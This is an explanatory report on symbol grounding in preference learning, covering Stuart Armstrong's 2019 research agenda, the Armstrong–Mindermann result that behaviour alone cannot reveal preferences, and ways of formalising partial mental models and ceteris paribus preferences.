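# Symbol Grounding for Partial Human Mental Models in Preference Learning

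## What is symbol grounding for human thoughts, and why does preference learning need it?

Symbol grounding is the task of establishing what a symbol stands for in the world. Philosophers and computer scientists first discussed it in relation to machines, asking how the symbols a program manipulates could mean anything. A related problem arises when an AI system has to learn what people want from the way they think. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates it with a person who thinks "I wish I was rich". A machine that could observe everything in that person's brain would record billions of neurons firing, with no labels. To get a preference out of the thought, it would have to work out which activity stands for "I", which for "rich", and which marks the situation as an imagined alternative to the real one.

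After finding the activity, the machine also needs to know what each piece refers to. "Rich" could mean having a large bank balance, not having to worry about the rent, or having more than the neighbours. These usually occur together, so the thinker never has to choose between them, but a machine acting on the wish might. If it multiplied everyone's bank balance by ten and prices rose to match, it would have delivered the larger balance but neither of the other two. "I" has to refer to this particular person, and presumably one who still has most of the same memories and friends after the money arrives. The wish also concerns a situation that does not exist, and the thinker has left most of its details unspecified.

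### Preference learning, mental models and reference

Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from their behaviour, feedback or thoughts, so that a machine can act on it. Much of the theory concerns inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches what someone does and infers the reward function behind it. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of a system that recommends films to a viewer who is still trying out genres and hasn't yet discovered that they like thrillers. They note that developers train language models on human preferences in a similar spirit. The standard method assumes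 that the person acts more or less optimally, which this viewer does not. Even when someone does, the observer cannot recover their exact reward function.

In the formal set-up, the researcher also defines what rewards are about before anyone observes anything, by writing down a set of possible states S and a set of possible actions A. The reward function R: S × A → ℝ then assigns a number to each state-action pair. Human thoughts don't come with such a list, so when someone thinks "rich", nobody has specified which states of the world count as rich. A reader of Armstrong's work raised this problem with him, asking what inputs the function he wants to construct would take and which set of states he would use for the real world.

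A person's thoughts have some structure. Psychologists often describe thinking in terms of mental models, which are internal representations of a situation that people use to predict, imagine and evaluate. The model behind "I wish I was rich" might contain a self, some money, and a few things the money would change. The referent of a thought, or of part of a thought, is the thing, property or situation it is about. Pesonen, in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, describes mental models as flexible knowledge structures that mix sensory and abstract information, and doubts that they get their content from reference. Scientific models often leave out or distort features of their targets but are still useful. On Pesonen's account, a mental model likewise represents something because it is adequate for its user's purposes, whether or not its parts refer to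 definite things in the world.

If that is right, "rich" may have no precise referent, and a preference learner should stop looking for one. This seems helpful, but the learner can't simply use the person's purposes to decide what their thoughts mean, because those purposes are a large part of what it is trying to learn.

### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

The original grounding problem grew out of a theory of intelligence. In the 1970s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that intelligent activity consists of symbol structures and processes that operate on them (Rhee, 2026, *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*). The worry was that a program handles symbols purely by their shape.

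Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, illustrated that worry with a thought experiment. He was responding to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, is served a burned one, and storms out without paying. A human reader would say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions it, and Schank's programs could give the same sort of answer. Searle imagined doing the program's work himself, locked in a room with batches of writing in Chinese, which he doesn't know, and an English rulebook for choosing which characters to return in response to those he receives. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He still understands none of the Chinese, because he has learned only how to match characters to one another and not what they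 refer to, whereas he knows that the English word "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers.

Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he would contain the entire system and still not know what the stories were about.

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, gave the problem its name and a narrower form. He asked how the interpretation of a symbol system could be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". His example is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone would go from one meaningless string to another. This is hard but may be possible, since codebreakers do something similar by drawing on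 a first language and their experience of the world. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language this way would have nothing to draw on, and Harnad thought this was closer to the situation of a purely symbolic mind.

He also sketched a solution that builds meaning up from the senses. A system would first form analogue copies of its sensory input, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. These copies would let it tell two inputs apart. It would then learn to filter the copies down to the features that reliably distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and anything else it might confuse them with. The word "horse" would name whatever has those features, and descriptions built from such names would inherit their grounding.

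Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, stress that Searle and Harnad had very different concerns. Searle was concerned with understanding, which he did not explain, and he meant his argument to count against neural networks as well as symbolic programs. Harnad asked only how internal symbols could be meaningful, whether or not the system understood anything, and he expected the problem to have a solution. This report's topic grew out of Harnad's question.

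### Reading someone else's symbols

Harnad takes the "meanings in our heads" for granted, but in preference learning the machine has to infer them. A person's thoughts already have meaning from a lifetime of dealing with money, rent and neighbours. The machine can observe the person's symbols but has not been given their meanings, so its position is more like a codebreaker's than that of someone learning a first language.

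Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, imagines a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, a Minoan script. Nobody can read the script, so the book is practically useless. A short text in both Linear A and English, like the Rosetta Stone, would make the whole encyclopaedia readable, even though the short text holds very little information of its own. Let *g* be the map from features of the world to the writer's terms, and *h* the map from those same features to the reader's terms. The bilingual text supplies the combined map h∘g⁻¹, which takes a writer's term back to a feature of the world and then to the reader's matching term. If a random process had generated the encyclopaedia, no short text could do this, because the translator would have to put all the facts about the world into the bilingual text.

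Armstrong then drops the assumption that both parties share a neat set of features "in the world". There is no crisp physical definition of "human being", and the writer was not using one. The reader only needs to understand roughly what the writer means. Assessing grounding therefore means judging another mind's knowledge, honesty and accuracy case by case. If two people each estimate how many others are in a room, it makes sense to trust the one inside, unless the lighting is poor and one of the figures is a convincing robot. Armstrong therefore replaces the question of whether an agent's symbols are well grounded with that of what they are "grounded *as*, and in what contexts".

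The best available guide to what a person's brain activity means is probably what the person says and does. Rhee argues that we have only ever judged whether other people are referring to Paris or to electrons by how they use the words, draw distinctions and accept corrections, never by inspecting their private mental contents. This is a fair description of how people understand each other, and it suggests that an interpreter could learn a lot without a brain scanner. The approach works less well for the thoughts Armstrong has in mind, because many of them are fleeting and never spoken, and people misreport the ones they do express, sometimes deliberately.

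### The 2019 research agenda

These ideas are part of a plan that Armstrong published in June 2019, *Research Agenda v0.9: Synthesising a human's preferences into a utility function*. A utility function scores whole outcomes by how good they are, and Armstrong wanted one that would adequately represent a single person's preferences at a given time. The Future of Life Institute (2019) described the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The AI does most of the inferring, while people supply the assumptions it needs to infer the right thing.

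Stuart Armstrong's plan starts from partial preferences, which are judgements that one option is better than another, other things being equal, made within a mental model that covers only a few features of a situation. An example is "I don't want to go down that alley, lest I get mugged". *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, a sympathetic critique, describes a partial preference as a simple comparison plus a context, which is the model the person was using at the time. Because people have few such models in mind at any moment, Armstrong would also count those they would form in response to brief hypothetical questions. He acknowledges that he is choosing to treat all these judgements as the person's preferences, and he doesn't claim to have discovered this in the brain.

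The AI then needs to ground the terms in each partial preference to know what the person was comparing. Next, it synthesizes the partial preferences by grouping similar ones, extending them to situations the person never considered, weighting each by how strongly the person holds it, and adding them up. Preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, raise or lower the weights of the others. Armstrong later worked through the procedure for a simple artificial agent in *Full toy model for preference learning*.

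In one of Armstrong's examples, a person wants to date someone because they believe it would make them happy and respected. Armstrong's AI would record "being happy" and "being respected" as the preferences and, if the belief were deluded, steer the person away from the relationship. To do that, the AI has to ground the thought correctly, as being about happiness and respect rather than this particular partner. If it gets that wrong, it will steer the person away from the relationship without good reason. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that identifying people's internal models matters most, because it determines which preferences there are to combine. Readers of the agenda have argued mostly about how to combine them.

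He required only that grounding be good enough to define partial preferences. The agenda does not need a full solution to Harnad's problem or a theory of meaning that would satisfy philosophers of language. For a thought about mugging, this standard looks achievable, because the thinker has ordinary streets and muggers in mind, and several slightly different readings of "mugged" would pick out the same events.

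The modest standard of "good enough" grounding may be demanding for some preferences. One commenter on the agenda reported valuing the existence of positive conscious experiences but having no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one, and asked how standard machine learning could extend that preference to every possible world. Armstrong replied that the difficulty belonged in the grounding step rather than the synthesis, and agreed that machine learning could not yet handle it. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it means that adequately grounding some of the things people care about most may require solving a large part of the philosophy of mind.

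### The machine's own variables

Another commenter pointed out that grounding the human's symbols is not enough, because the finished utility function must also connect to the internal variables the AI uses to model the world and choose its actions. Making this connection takes little extra work for a system that plays a game, because its designers fix what it can sense and do, but more for a system that acts in the open world. So there are two grounding problems, one for the person's concepts and one for the machine's. In the Linear A story, the second is assumed to be solved, since the reader already knows English and what the English words refer to.

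Researchers disagree about whether current systems meet that condition. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some language models do. In their view, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of people and texts, and if training favoured the state because it carried that information. They argue that fine-tuning a model to give accurate answers can meet both requirements, even if the model has no cameras or body. Some experimental evidence supports the broader idea that grounding can arise without anyone designing it in. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) traced a form of it to the middle layers of the networks studied, where the models gather information about the surrounding environment and use it to predict words.

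In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek* (2025), Harnad still calls language models ungrounded tools for a grounded user, much like dictionaries, and holds that only a system able to interact with the things its words refer to could understand them. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument: the models get around the grounding problem by relying on text that people have already grounded, and can only subtract from that grounding, through hallucination. In his 2020 post, Armstrong also thought the symbols of the GPT models were almost certainly ungrounded, and inferred that such models would level off at or near the best that humans could then do. He proposed giving a model all the physics papers written up to 1904 to test whether it comes up with relativity, which he thought it could do only if it understood physics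 in a grounded way.

Preference learning needs the machine's variables to line up with the person's, and a machine could refer to the world correctly without meeting this requirement. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of language models may be partly or wholly "alien", because training rewards whatever helps with prediction, whether or not it divides up the world as people do. In Armstrong's notation, *g* and *h* would then start from different sets of features, and some human terms would have no counterpart to map to. For example, the machine might track household assets precisely but have nothing that corresponds to feeling secure about the rent.

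The commenter who raised the second problem also wondered whether solving both would make partial preferences unnecessary, since the machine could then be told to pursue whatever "human values" means to people, translated into its own variables. That would work if the phrase already had a definite referent, but Armstrong thinks it does not. Speaking to the Future of Life Institute, he gave the example of a dubious politician who wins an election and starts to behave in authoritarian ways. People have a category for tyranny, which they should resist, and one for the normal democratic process, which they should put up with. The new situation has features of both, and most people have never considered it, so they do not yet have a preference about it that "human values" could refer to.

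## Why is behaviour not enough?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do, as an economist infers tastes from purchases. Both ignore people's thoughts and so don't have to ground them, but people make mistakes, so their behaviour doesn't always show what they want. Someone with no retirement savings may care little about old age, or may care a great deal and be bad at planning, and their bank statements look the same either way.

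In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that without some assumption about how people make mistakes, their behaviour is compatible with any preferences. Watching people for longer therefore does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that the usual remedy, choosing the simplest explanation, does not help.

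### One policy, many explanations

In Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up, a policy π gives the action a person would take in every possible state. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner includes everything between what a person wants and what they do, such as biases, false beliefs and forgetfulness as well as good reasoning. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) = π. The observer is looking for a "reasonable" pair, one that agrees with human judgements about when the person is being rational. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so more data cannot help.

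Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner outputs π when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because the planner can output π whatever reward function it receives.

A reader of Armstrong thought that one everyday choice would rule out most of these pairs. The reader had picked up a knife and made a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves. Suppose the same person then takes ham from the fridge without realising it has gone off, although there is cheese on the same shelf. The table gives five pairs that produce both actions.

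| Pair | How the planner chooses | Reward for sandwich / stabbing | Reward for bad ham / cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Picks the best option, but mistakes bad ham for fresh | 1 / −1 | −1 / 0 |
| Indifferent | Ignores the reward and outputs the observed actions | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Greedy | Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
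| Reasonable, both signs flipped | Acts as the first planner would if every reward had the opposite sign | −1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |

In the indifferent pair, the person wants nothing and acts this way regardless. In the greedy pair, they want to do everything they do, including eating the bad ham. In the anti-greedy pair, they always choose what they like least. In the last pair, they want to be stabbed and poisoned but are very bad at getting what they want, and the bad ham satisfies them only by luck.

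Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. The first is the scale of the rewards, which is harmless because multiplying every reward by ten leaves the person's preferences unchanged. The second is that several reward functions may explain what someone does in one environment, but if the person plans optimally, an observer can narrow down the candidates by watching the person in other environments. Irrationality adds a third ambiguity, which may remain however many environments the observer uses.

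This matters for a machine that has to act on the person's behalf. The regret of a policy is the reward it loses compared with the best policy available. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals. If the machine cannot rule out any reward function, then for whatever policy m it follows,

max over R of Reg(m, R) ≥ ½ × max over m′ and R of Reg(m′, R).

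Whatever policy the machine follows, the person might have preferences for which that policy is at least half as bad as the worst possible case.

### Why simplicity does not help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Applying the planner to the reward in a compatible pair produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs (indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy) are hardly more complex than the policy. Given a program for the policy, the greedy pair needs one line that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and another that picks the action with the highest reward. Flipping both signs of the reasonable pair adds only two minus signs, so preferring simpler pairs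 barely helps to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

The argument also depends on the reasonable pair being more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is and give supporting arguments. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. This is anchoring bias, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong the pull is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail. According to the indifferent and greedy pairs, people never make mistakes, and according to the anti-greedy pair they make the same mistake at every step.

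A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper in 2018, objected that an early version assumed this extra complexity without justifying it, but found the authors' reply convincing. The conjecture is plausible, but the argument for it still has a gap. A brain produces the behaviour, and the shortest program for that behaviour might itself apply a flawed planner to something like goals. If so, the reasonable pair would be about as simple as the degenerate ones. Even then, its flipped twin would be only a few symbols longer, a difference small enough to depend on the choice of programming language.

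Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length does not exclude the indifferent pair, because it runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that is indifferent in some states and greedy in others. Rohin Shah, who republished Armstrong's post in a series on value learning, cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and took it only as suggestive evidence about the simplicity penalties that machine learning engineers use.

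Armstrong agreed with the sandwich-maker that a little information excludes the pairs in the table. Assuming that people are neither always rational nor always anti-rational removes several of them. But many other pairs are nearly as simple and nearly as bad, and he thought that anyone who excluded them all would end up writing the reasonable reward function by hand. The sandwich-maker expected a modest set of labelled examples to generalise. They did not settle this, but labelling "made a sandwich" as a success already adds information that the behaviour alone does not contain.

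### The chocolate auction

*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) gives an example where the rival explanations are harder to dismiss as silly than the pairs in the table. Someone is bidding for chocolate in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidders have no reason to bid anything but their true valuation. The auctioneer calls milk chocolate "sweet" and dark chocolate "sour", and mentions a random number before each sale. Say the person bids about 8 for milk and 5 for dark, and a little more or less depending on the number.

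The obvious explanation is that they prefer milk and have an anchoring bias. But they might enjoy naming numbers close to ones they have just heard, in which case the shift reflects a preference and is rational. They might also prefer dark chocolate, valuing it at 8 and milk at 5, but have a "connotation bias" that adds 3 to anything called sweet and subtracts 3 from anything called sour. Or the words might change how much they enjoy the chocolate, much as a placebo can work on someone who knows it is a placebo. In that case, the best present for them might be dark chocolate with a nicer description. With two explanations for the effect of the number and three for the higher bids on milk, six combinations of preferences and biases lead to identical bids.

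Letting the person choose the number would not settle which of these explanations is right, even though they predict different choices. Someone who enjoys naming nearby numbers would choose a low one, to get that satisfaction while bidding less. Someone who knows they have an anchoring bias would choose what they were going to bid anyway, and someone unaware of it might choose at random. But Armstrong points out that an observer who insists the person is rational can explain any of these results by adding another preference, such as a liking for naming one's true valuation when asked. This seems contrived only to someone who already assumes that people want money and are fairly good at pursuing it. Armstrong thinks those assumptions are true, but the machine cannot learn them from its observations alone.

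*Preferences and biases, the information argument* claims that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their behaviour does. One commenter doubted this because behaviour contains a great deal of information. Armstrong answered that the hypothesis "humans are always fully rational" explains all of that behaviour and is simpler than any account that includes biases.

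### Looking inside the agent

*Occam's razor* concerns behaviour, so an obvious next step is to look inside the person's head. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* lists this as one way around the impossibility result. *Learning human preferences*, a 2020 post by Armstrong, distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge is what the agent does in response to any input. White-box knowledge, which a perfect brain scan would give, adds the algorithm that produces the behaviour, including how its modules connect. Structured white-box knowledge also includes what each module does or means, for example that one holds beliefs and another holds preferences.

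Different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, and engineers who model unknown systems choose between them by simplicity or by what works for their purpose. Armstrong thinks simplicity works well for choosing an algorithm, but it works badly for choosing labels, because different labels can fit the same algorithm.

For example, a heating controller might store two numbers, 18 and 21, and turn on the heater whenever the first is lower than the second. A thermometer updates the first number and a dial updates the second. An engineer would label 18 as the controller's belief about the room and 21 as its preference. If the labels are swapped, the controller believes the room is at 21 degrees, wants it at 18, and heats it anyway. The program is the same in both cases, and so is the diagram, in which two modules take input from outside and feed a third that selects the action.

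A labelling can also move the boundaries between modules. The belief and preference modules can shrink until they only pass information along, while the "action selector" contains the rest of the program. This is almost exactly the indifferent planner, and it is simpler than a sensible labelling because it doesn't need to specify where the modules begin and end.

Armstrong's earlier post on assigning values to agents has an even smaller example. An agent keeps pressing one button until an outside observer presses a button marked X. The agent then switches to a different button. Pressing X might be coercive brain surgery that stops the agent from doing what it wants, or it might free the agent from an annoying obligation, or change which button gives it pleasure. We know the agent's full algorithm, and all three descriptions fit it.

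White-box knowledge can still help a great deal. In an appendix to *Occam's razor*, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob. Only an unlikely pair of tens could beat her very strong hand, but Bob's confident play suggests that he will win. Alice calls, and two different programs could explain why. She may want Bob's money, in which case her program estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are good. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, in which case it estimates her chances from his behaviour and calls if they are poor.

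We can read Alice's motives this way only if a variable called "board" really stands for the cards on the table. Armstrong and Mindermann identify this as the symbol grounding problem. If Alice were human, the problem would concern her brain.

### Normative assumptions

A normative assumption is a stipulation about what counts as a preference, or as rational behaviour, that no observation can supply. One example is "anchoring is a bias". Armstrong uses the broader term "structural assumption" for stipulations that may also concern beliefs or other parts of an agent, such as the requirement that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs. Under that requirement, a heating controller's thermometer reading, which changes all day, would count as its belief, and its dial setting, which hardly moves, would count as its preference.

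People constantly make assumptions like these when they judge what others want and where others are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. But the agreement is far from complete. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a study in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. A machine that uses human assumptions therefore has to use those of particular people.

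The main normative assumption in Armstrong's research agenda is that a person's partial preferences, which it locates in their mental models, are what the person wants. Someone else could count the person's choices or pleasure instead, and no brain scan would settle who was right. The assumption gives sensible answers in the examples above. In the mental model of the person at the fridge, the ham is fresh, so they prefer fresh ham and have made a mistake. If the bidder imagines eating each chocolate and likes the dark one better, that comparison involves no random numbers, so the effect of the number counts as a bias. But the assumption requires the machine to ground the person's partial preferences.

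Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether preferences are mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists in the 1930s tried to separate utility from pleasure but still treated preferences as mental evaluations. On the behavioural view, common in economics today, preferring one thing to another is just choosing it, or being disposed to choose it. Most philosophers of decision theory take the mentalist view that a preference is a state of mind that helps to explain the choice.

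*Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma, 2021) defends the behavioural view. People choose out of habit, impulse, obligation and careful thought, and economists have applied the same models to rats and pigeons, so a theory that doesn't depend on the psychology behind choices has advantages. Thoma's main argument is that people don't plausibly have mental states as specific as the preferences decision theory needs. People explain their actions by broad desires, such as wanting some coffee, but the theory needs preferences over much more specific options, such as having coffee in the morning, when not running late, with enough left for a flatmate.

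This criticism does little to weaken Armstrong's approach, because partial preferences are coarse too, and the machine constructs the detailed ranking later. The behavioural view is less useful to him, because if preferring is choosing, we can hardly say that someone chose against their own preferences, and those are the cases a helpful machine most needs to detect. Thoma also accepts that a behavioural theory must describe the options as the agent sees them. The person at the fridge chose what they took to be fresh ham, and an observer cannot say so without knowing something about their mind.

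Developers who train AI systems on human feedback also rely on normative assumptions, even if they never write them down. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) explain in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that such training requires a model of how people form preferences, and that a poor model risks producing a poor reward function. They studied whether one can instead influence people to express preferences in line with the model.

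### Whether preferences are in the agent at all

A commenter on Armstrong's three levels objected that there may be nothing inside an agent to label "preferences". Preferences might instead be a function of many internal quantities that only outside observers compute and that would be of no use to the program's author.

Armstrong mostly accepts this. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he says that having preferences is an interpretation people choose to make of an agent, not a fact about the world. He compares this interpretation to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The stance works well for predicting the outcome when the program AlphaZero plays Go. Dennett's purpose is prediction, whereas Armstrong wants to identify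 people's preferences so that a machine can satisfy them. Predicting people and identifying their preferences seem to go together because people use empathy to do both at once. A machine without human empathy could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational.

The commenter Veedrac replied that some preferences are plain facts. Veedrac prefers a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and said that anyone who denies Veedrac has this preference is wrong about the world. Veedrac compared this to temperature: someone could invent a scale on which hotter things get lower numbers, but some things would still be hotter than others. Likewise, Veedrac argued, the existence of many possible reward functions does not show that preferences are subjective. Armstrong answered that a generic outside observer would not attribute any particular preferences to people,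 and that it is enough for people to have them by their own judgement.

Veedrac seems right that agony is bad for the person whatever stance an observer chooses. But Armstrong's practical conclusion still holds, because a machine would have to identify which brain states are agony and be told to count them against an outcome. The original objection also matters less than it first appears, because a learner can use a function computed by onlookers as long as someone specifies it.

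### Whether a modular description is simpler

Another commenter challenged the claim that simplicity favours bad labels. Programs that reuse well-chosen modules are shorter than programs full of copied code, and "preferences" may be one of those modules. In a hockey game, the teams switch ends at the start of the second period. Someone who describes each team as trying to score in a particular goal only has to swap the two goals, whereas someone who describes the players' movements directly has to start again. If the idea of preferences is this useful to people, it will probably be useful to an AI too.

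Armstrong replied that the modules that best shorten a description are unlikely to be the ones that best separate preferences from everything else, and that some divisions seem simple to people only because they already have a theory of mind. But he conceded that the commenter might be right and that researchers should investigate. The hockey example shows that descriptions are shorter when they include some notion of a goal, but not that this notion would separate preference from bias in the same place people do, which is the whole difficulty in the chocolate auction.

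Armstrong (2020), in an earlier post also called *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples are enough. Programmers tell the system that anchoring is a bias and that people are at least weakly rational, and it forms categories close to the human ones. It can then start to learn what people want from psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction. Without the examples, it could treat this writing as just more behaviour to predict, like the speeches of a dishonest politician.

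In the pessimistic scenario, the examples don't generalise, because preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled. Anchoring, for example, is formally very close to a taste, and looks quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias. *What are biases anyway* similarly argues that "bias" covers many different types of object. Parts of the brain also do several jobs. Moral feelings about purity, for instance, reuse some of the machinery of disgust. The system's categories would then match human ones on the labelled cases and go wrong elsewhere. More intelligence would not fix this, just as it would not help an image classifier whose labels were wrong or too few. Pointing the system to the part of the brain that interprets other people might not help either, since that part may be just as entangled with the rest.

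Sammy Martin, one of Armstrong's readers, suggested a way to make fewer assumptions. People often approve of things they don't do, and they discount the future less when they say what they want than when they act. A system that compared approval with action could treat some of the differences as signs of bias. This looks useful, but it assumes that a person's preferences are the same when acting and when judging, and Martin accepts that some labelling would still be necessary.

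From training on much of what people have written, language models have learned a good deal about how people ascribe mental states, which is some evidence for the optimistic scenario. But a system can predict what people would call a preference without trying to satisfy it. Its designers still have to specify that it should use people's judgements about what counts as a preference.

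## What is a partial mental model, and how can it be written down?

A partial mental model represents a few features of a situation and leaves the rest unspecified. Someone deciding whether to walk or run home might consider how tired they are, how they would look running, and whether they will be late to meet a friend, but not the GDP of Sweden. To use their judgement, a machine has to identify which possible worlds they were comparing, although they thought about only a tiny part of each.

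Armstrong tried three ways of writing this down in 2019, and replaced the first two within about six months.

### Foreground and background

His first definition describes each possible world by the values of N variables. A partial model splits these into a foreground Y, which holds the features the person is thinking about, and a background Z, which holds everything else. Adding a foreground value y to a background value z gives a complete world, y + z. A partial preference consists of two foreground values, y⁺ and y⁻, and the judgement that

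for all z in Z, y⁺ + z is a better world than y⁻ + z.

For someone who would rather run home, y⁺ is running and y⁻ is walking. The background z includes Sweden's GDP, the distance from Earth to the space probe Voyager 2, and the number of people who die of malaria. Because the same z appears on both sides, these facts are the same whether the person runs or walks. The person may still care a great deal about malaria, since the definition requires only that the number of deaths makes no difference to whether running is better than walking.

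This is true only while the background stays within a normal range. If Voyager 2 were about to land on the person's head, or malaria had killed 99.999% of the population, they would choose a different speed, so Z has to exclude such values. Within the normal range, the person can be badly wrong about the background without affecting the judgement. Whether they think malaria kills thousands of people or millions is irrelevant to the walk home. But nobody has written down where the normal range ends. Armstrong calls people's definitions of Z implicit, incomplete and often wrong, and he thinks that being able to say which values are irrelevant is a key part of both symbol grounding and the frame problem.

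### The frame problem

The frame problem began as a technical difficulty in logic-based AI, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains. Suppose a programmer writes one rule for how painting an object changes its colour and another for how moving it changes its position. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. The program can deduce that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rule rules out that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer could add a rule for every property that each action does not change, but M actions and N properties would need almost M × N of these rules. Researchers have more or less solved this version with logics that assume a property stays the same unless there is evidence that it changed.

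Philosophers took up the broader question of how a thinker can tell what is relevant. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, it should update its record of where the cup is and leave its record of the teapot alone. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. Telling the robot to consider only relevant facts does not help much, because relevance depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that part of the shelf is now clear. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress here, because the robot must first pick out the relevant features to recognise which context it is in, and it needs a wider context to pick them out.

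A machine that reads someone's partial preferences has a slightly easier task, since the person has already decided what is relevant and the machine only has to recover that decision. But it can't recover the decision just by noting what is missing from the thought. Sweden's GDP and an unseen patch of ice on the pavement are both missing from the thought about running home, but the ice is highly relevant.

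Holding "everything else" constant also depends on what counts as a thing. The philosopher Jerry Fodor invented the "fridgeon", which is any particle at a time when Fodor's fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge changes a property of every particle in the universe. If Z contained similar variables that depended on whether the person runs or walks, a world where they run and a world where they walk could never share a background. Splitting foreground from background therefore requires choosing an ontology, the set of kinds of thing and property the model recognises. For preference learning, this ontology should presumably be the one the person was thinking in.

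### Equal or normal

Armstrong suspected that others had already worked on his idea and asked his readers for search terms. Logicians have studied such preferences since the 1950s as *ceteris paribus*, or "other things being equal", preferences. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) quote the philosopher Hansson, who said while choosing a living room table, "A round table is better than a square one." Hansson was comparing tables that don't differ significantly in height, wood, price and so on, not claiming that any round table is better than any square one.

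*Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2008) distinguishes two meanings of "ceteris paribus" that other writers often conflate. The first is "all other things being equal". Suppose someone prefers a raincoat to an umbrella, whether or not they have their boots. They would still rather have an umbrella and boots than a raincoat and no boots, but this is no counterexample, because the boots have changed too. The paper therefore sorts possible worlds into classes that agree on the facts held constant, here the boots, and compares worlds only within a class. The second meaning is "all other things being normal". Someone who prefers red wine to white may make an exception when eating fish, because they see a fish dinner as an abnormal condition that their general preference doesn't cover.

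Armstrong's definition uses both ideas. Putting the same z on both sides keeps other things equal, and restricting z to Z keeps them normal. Equality alone would not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) gives the example of a man who prefers red wine to white, but not if the red is poisoned and the white is not. Even if we hold the poison constant, so that the red bottle contains it whichever wine he drinks, he will still want the white. We can safely act on his preference for red only if Z excludes poisoned bottles.

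The logic that van Benthem and colleagues develop can express a preference under normal conditions if those conditions can be listed finitely, but whoever builds the model must supply the list. In preference learning, the machine builds the model, so it needs a list of the conditions the thinker took for granted.

### Ranking more than two worlds

The foreground and background definition can express "I prefer a chocolate ice-cream to getting kicked in the groin" but not "the more people smile, the better the world is", because it compares only two foreground values. The second preference involves more than two, since three smiling people are better than two and two are better than one. In *Toy model piece 1: partial preferences revisited*, Armstrong therefore redefined a partial preference as a preorder on the set of worlds. A preorder is a relation ≤ in which every world satisfies w ≤ w,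 and in which w₁ ≤ w₂ and w₂ ≤ w₃ together imply w₁ ≤ w₃. If w(n, v) is a world with n smiling people and everything else as v describes, then w(n, v) ≤ w(m, v) whenever n ≤ m, while worlds with different v remain incomparable.

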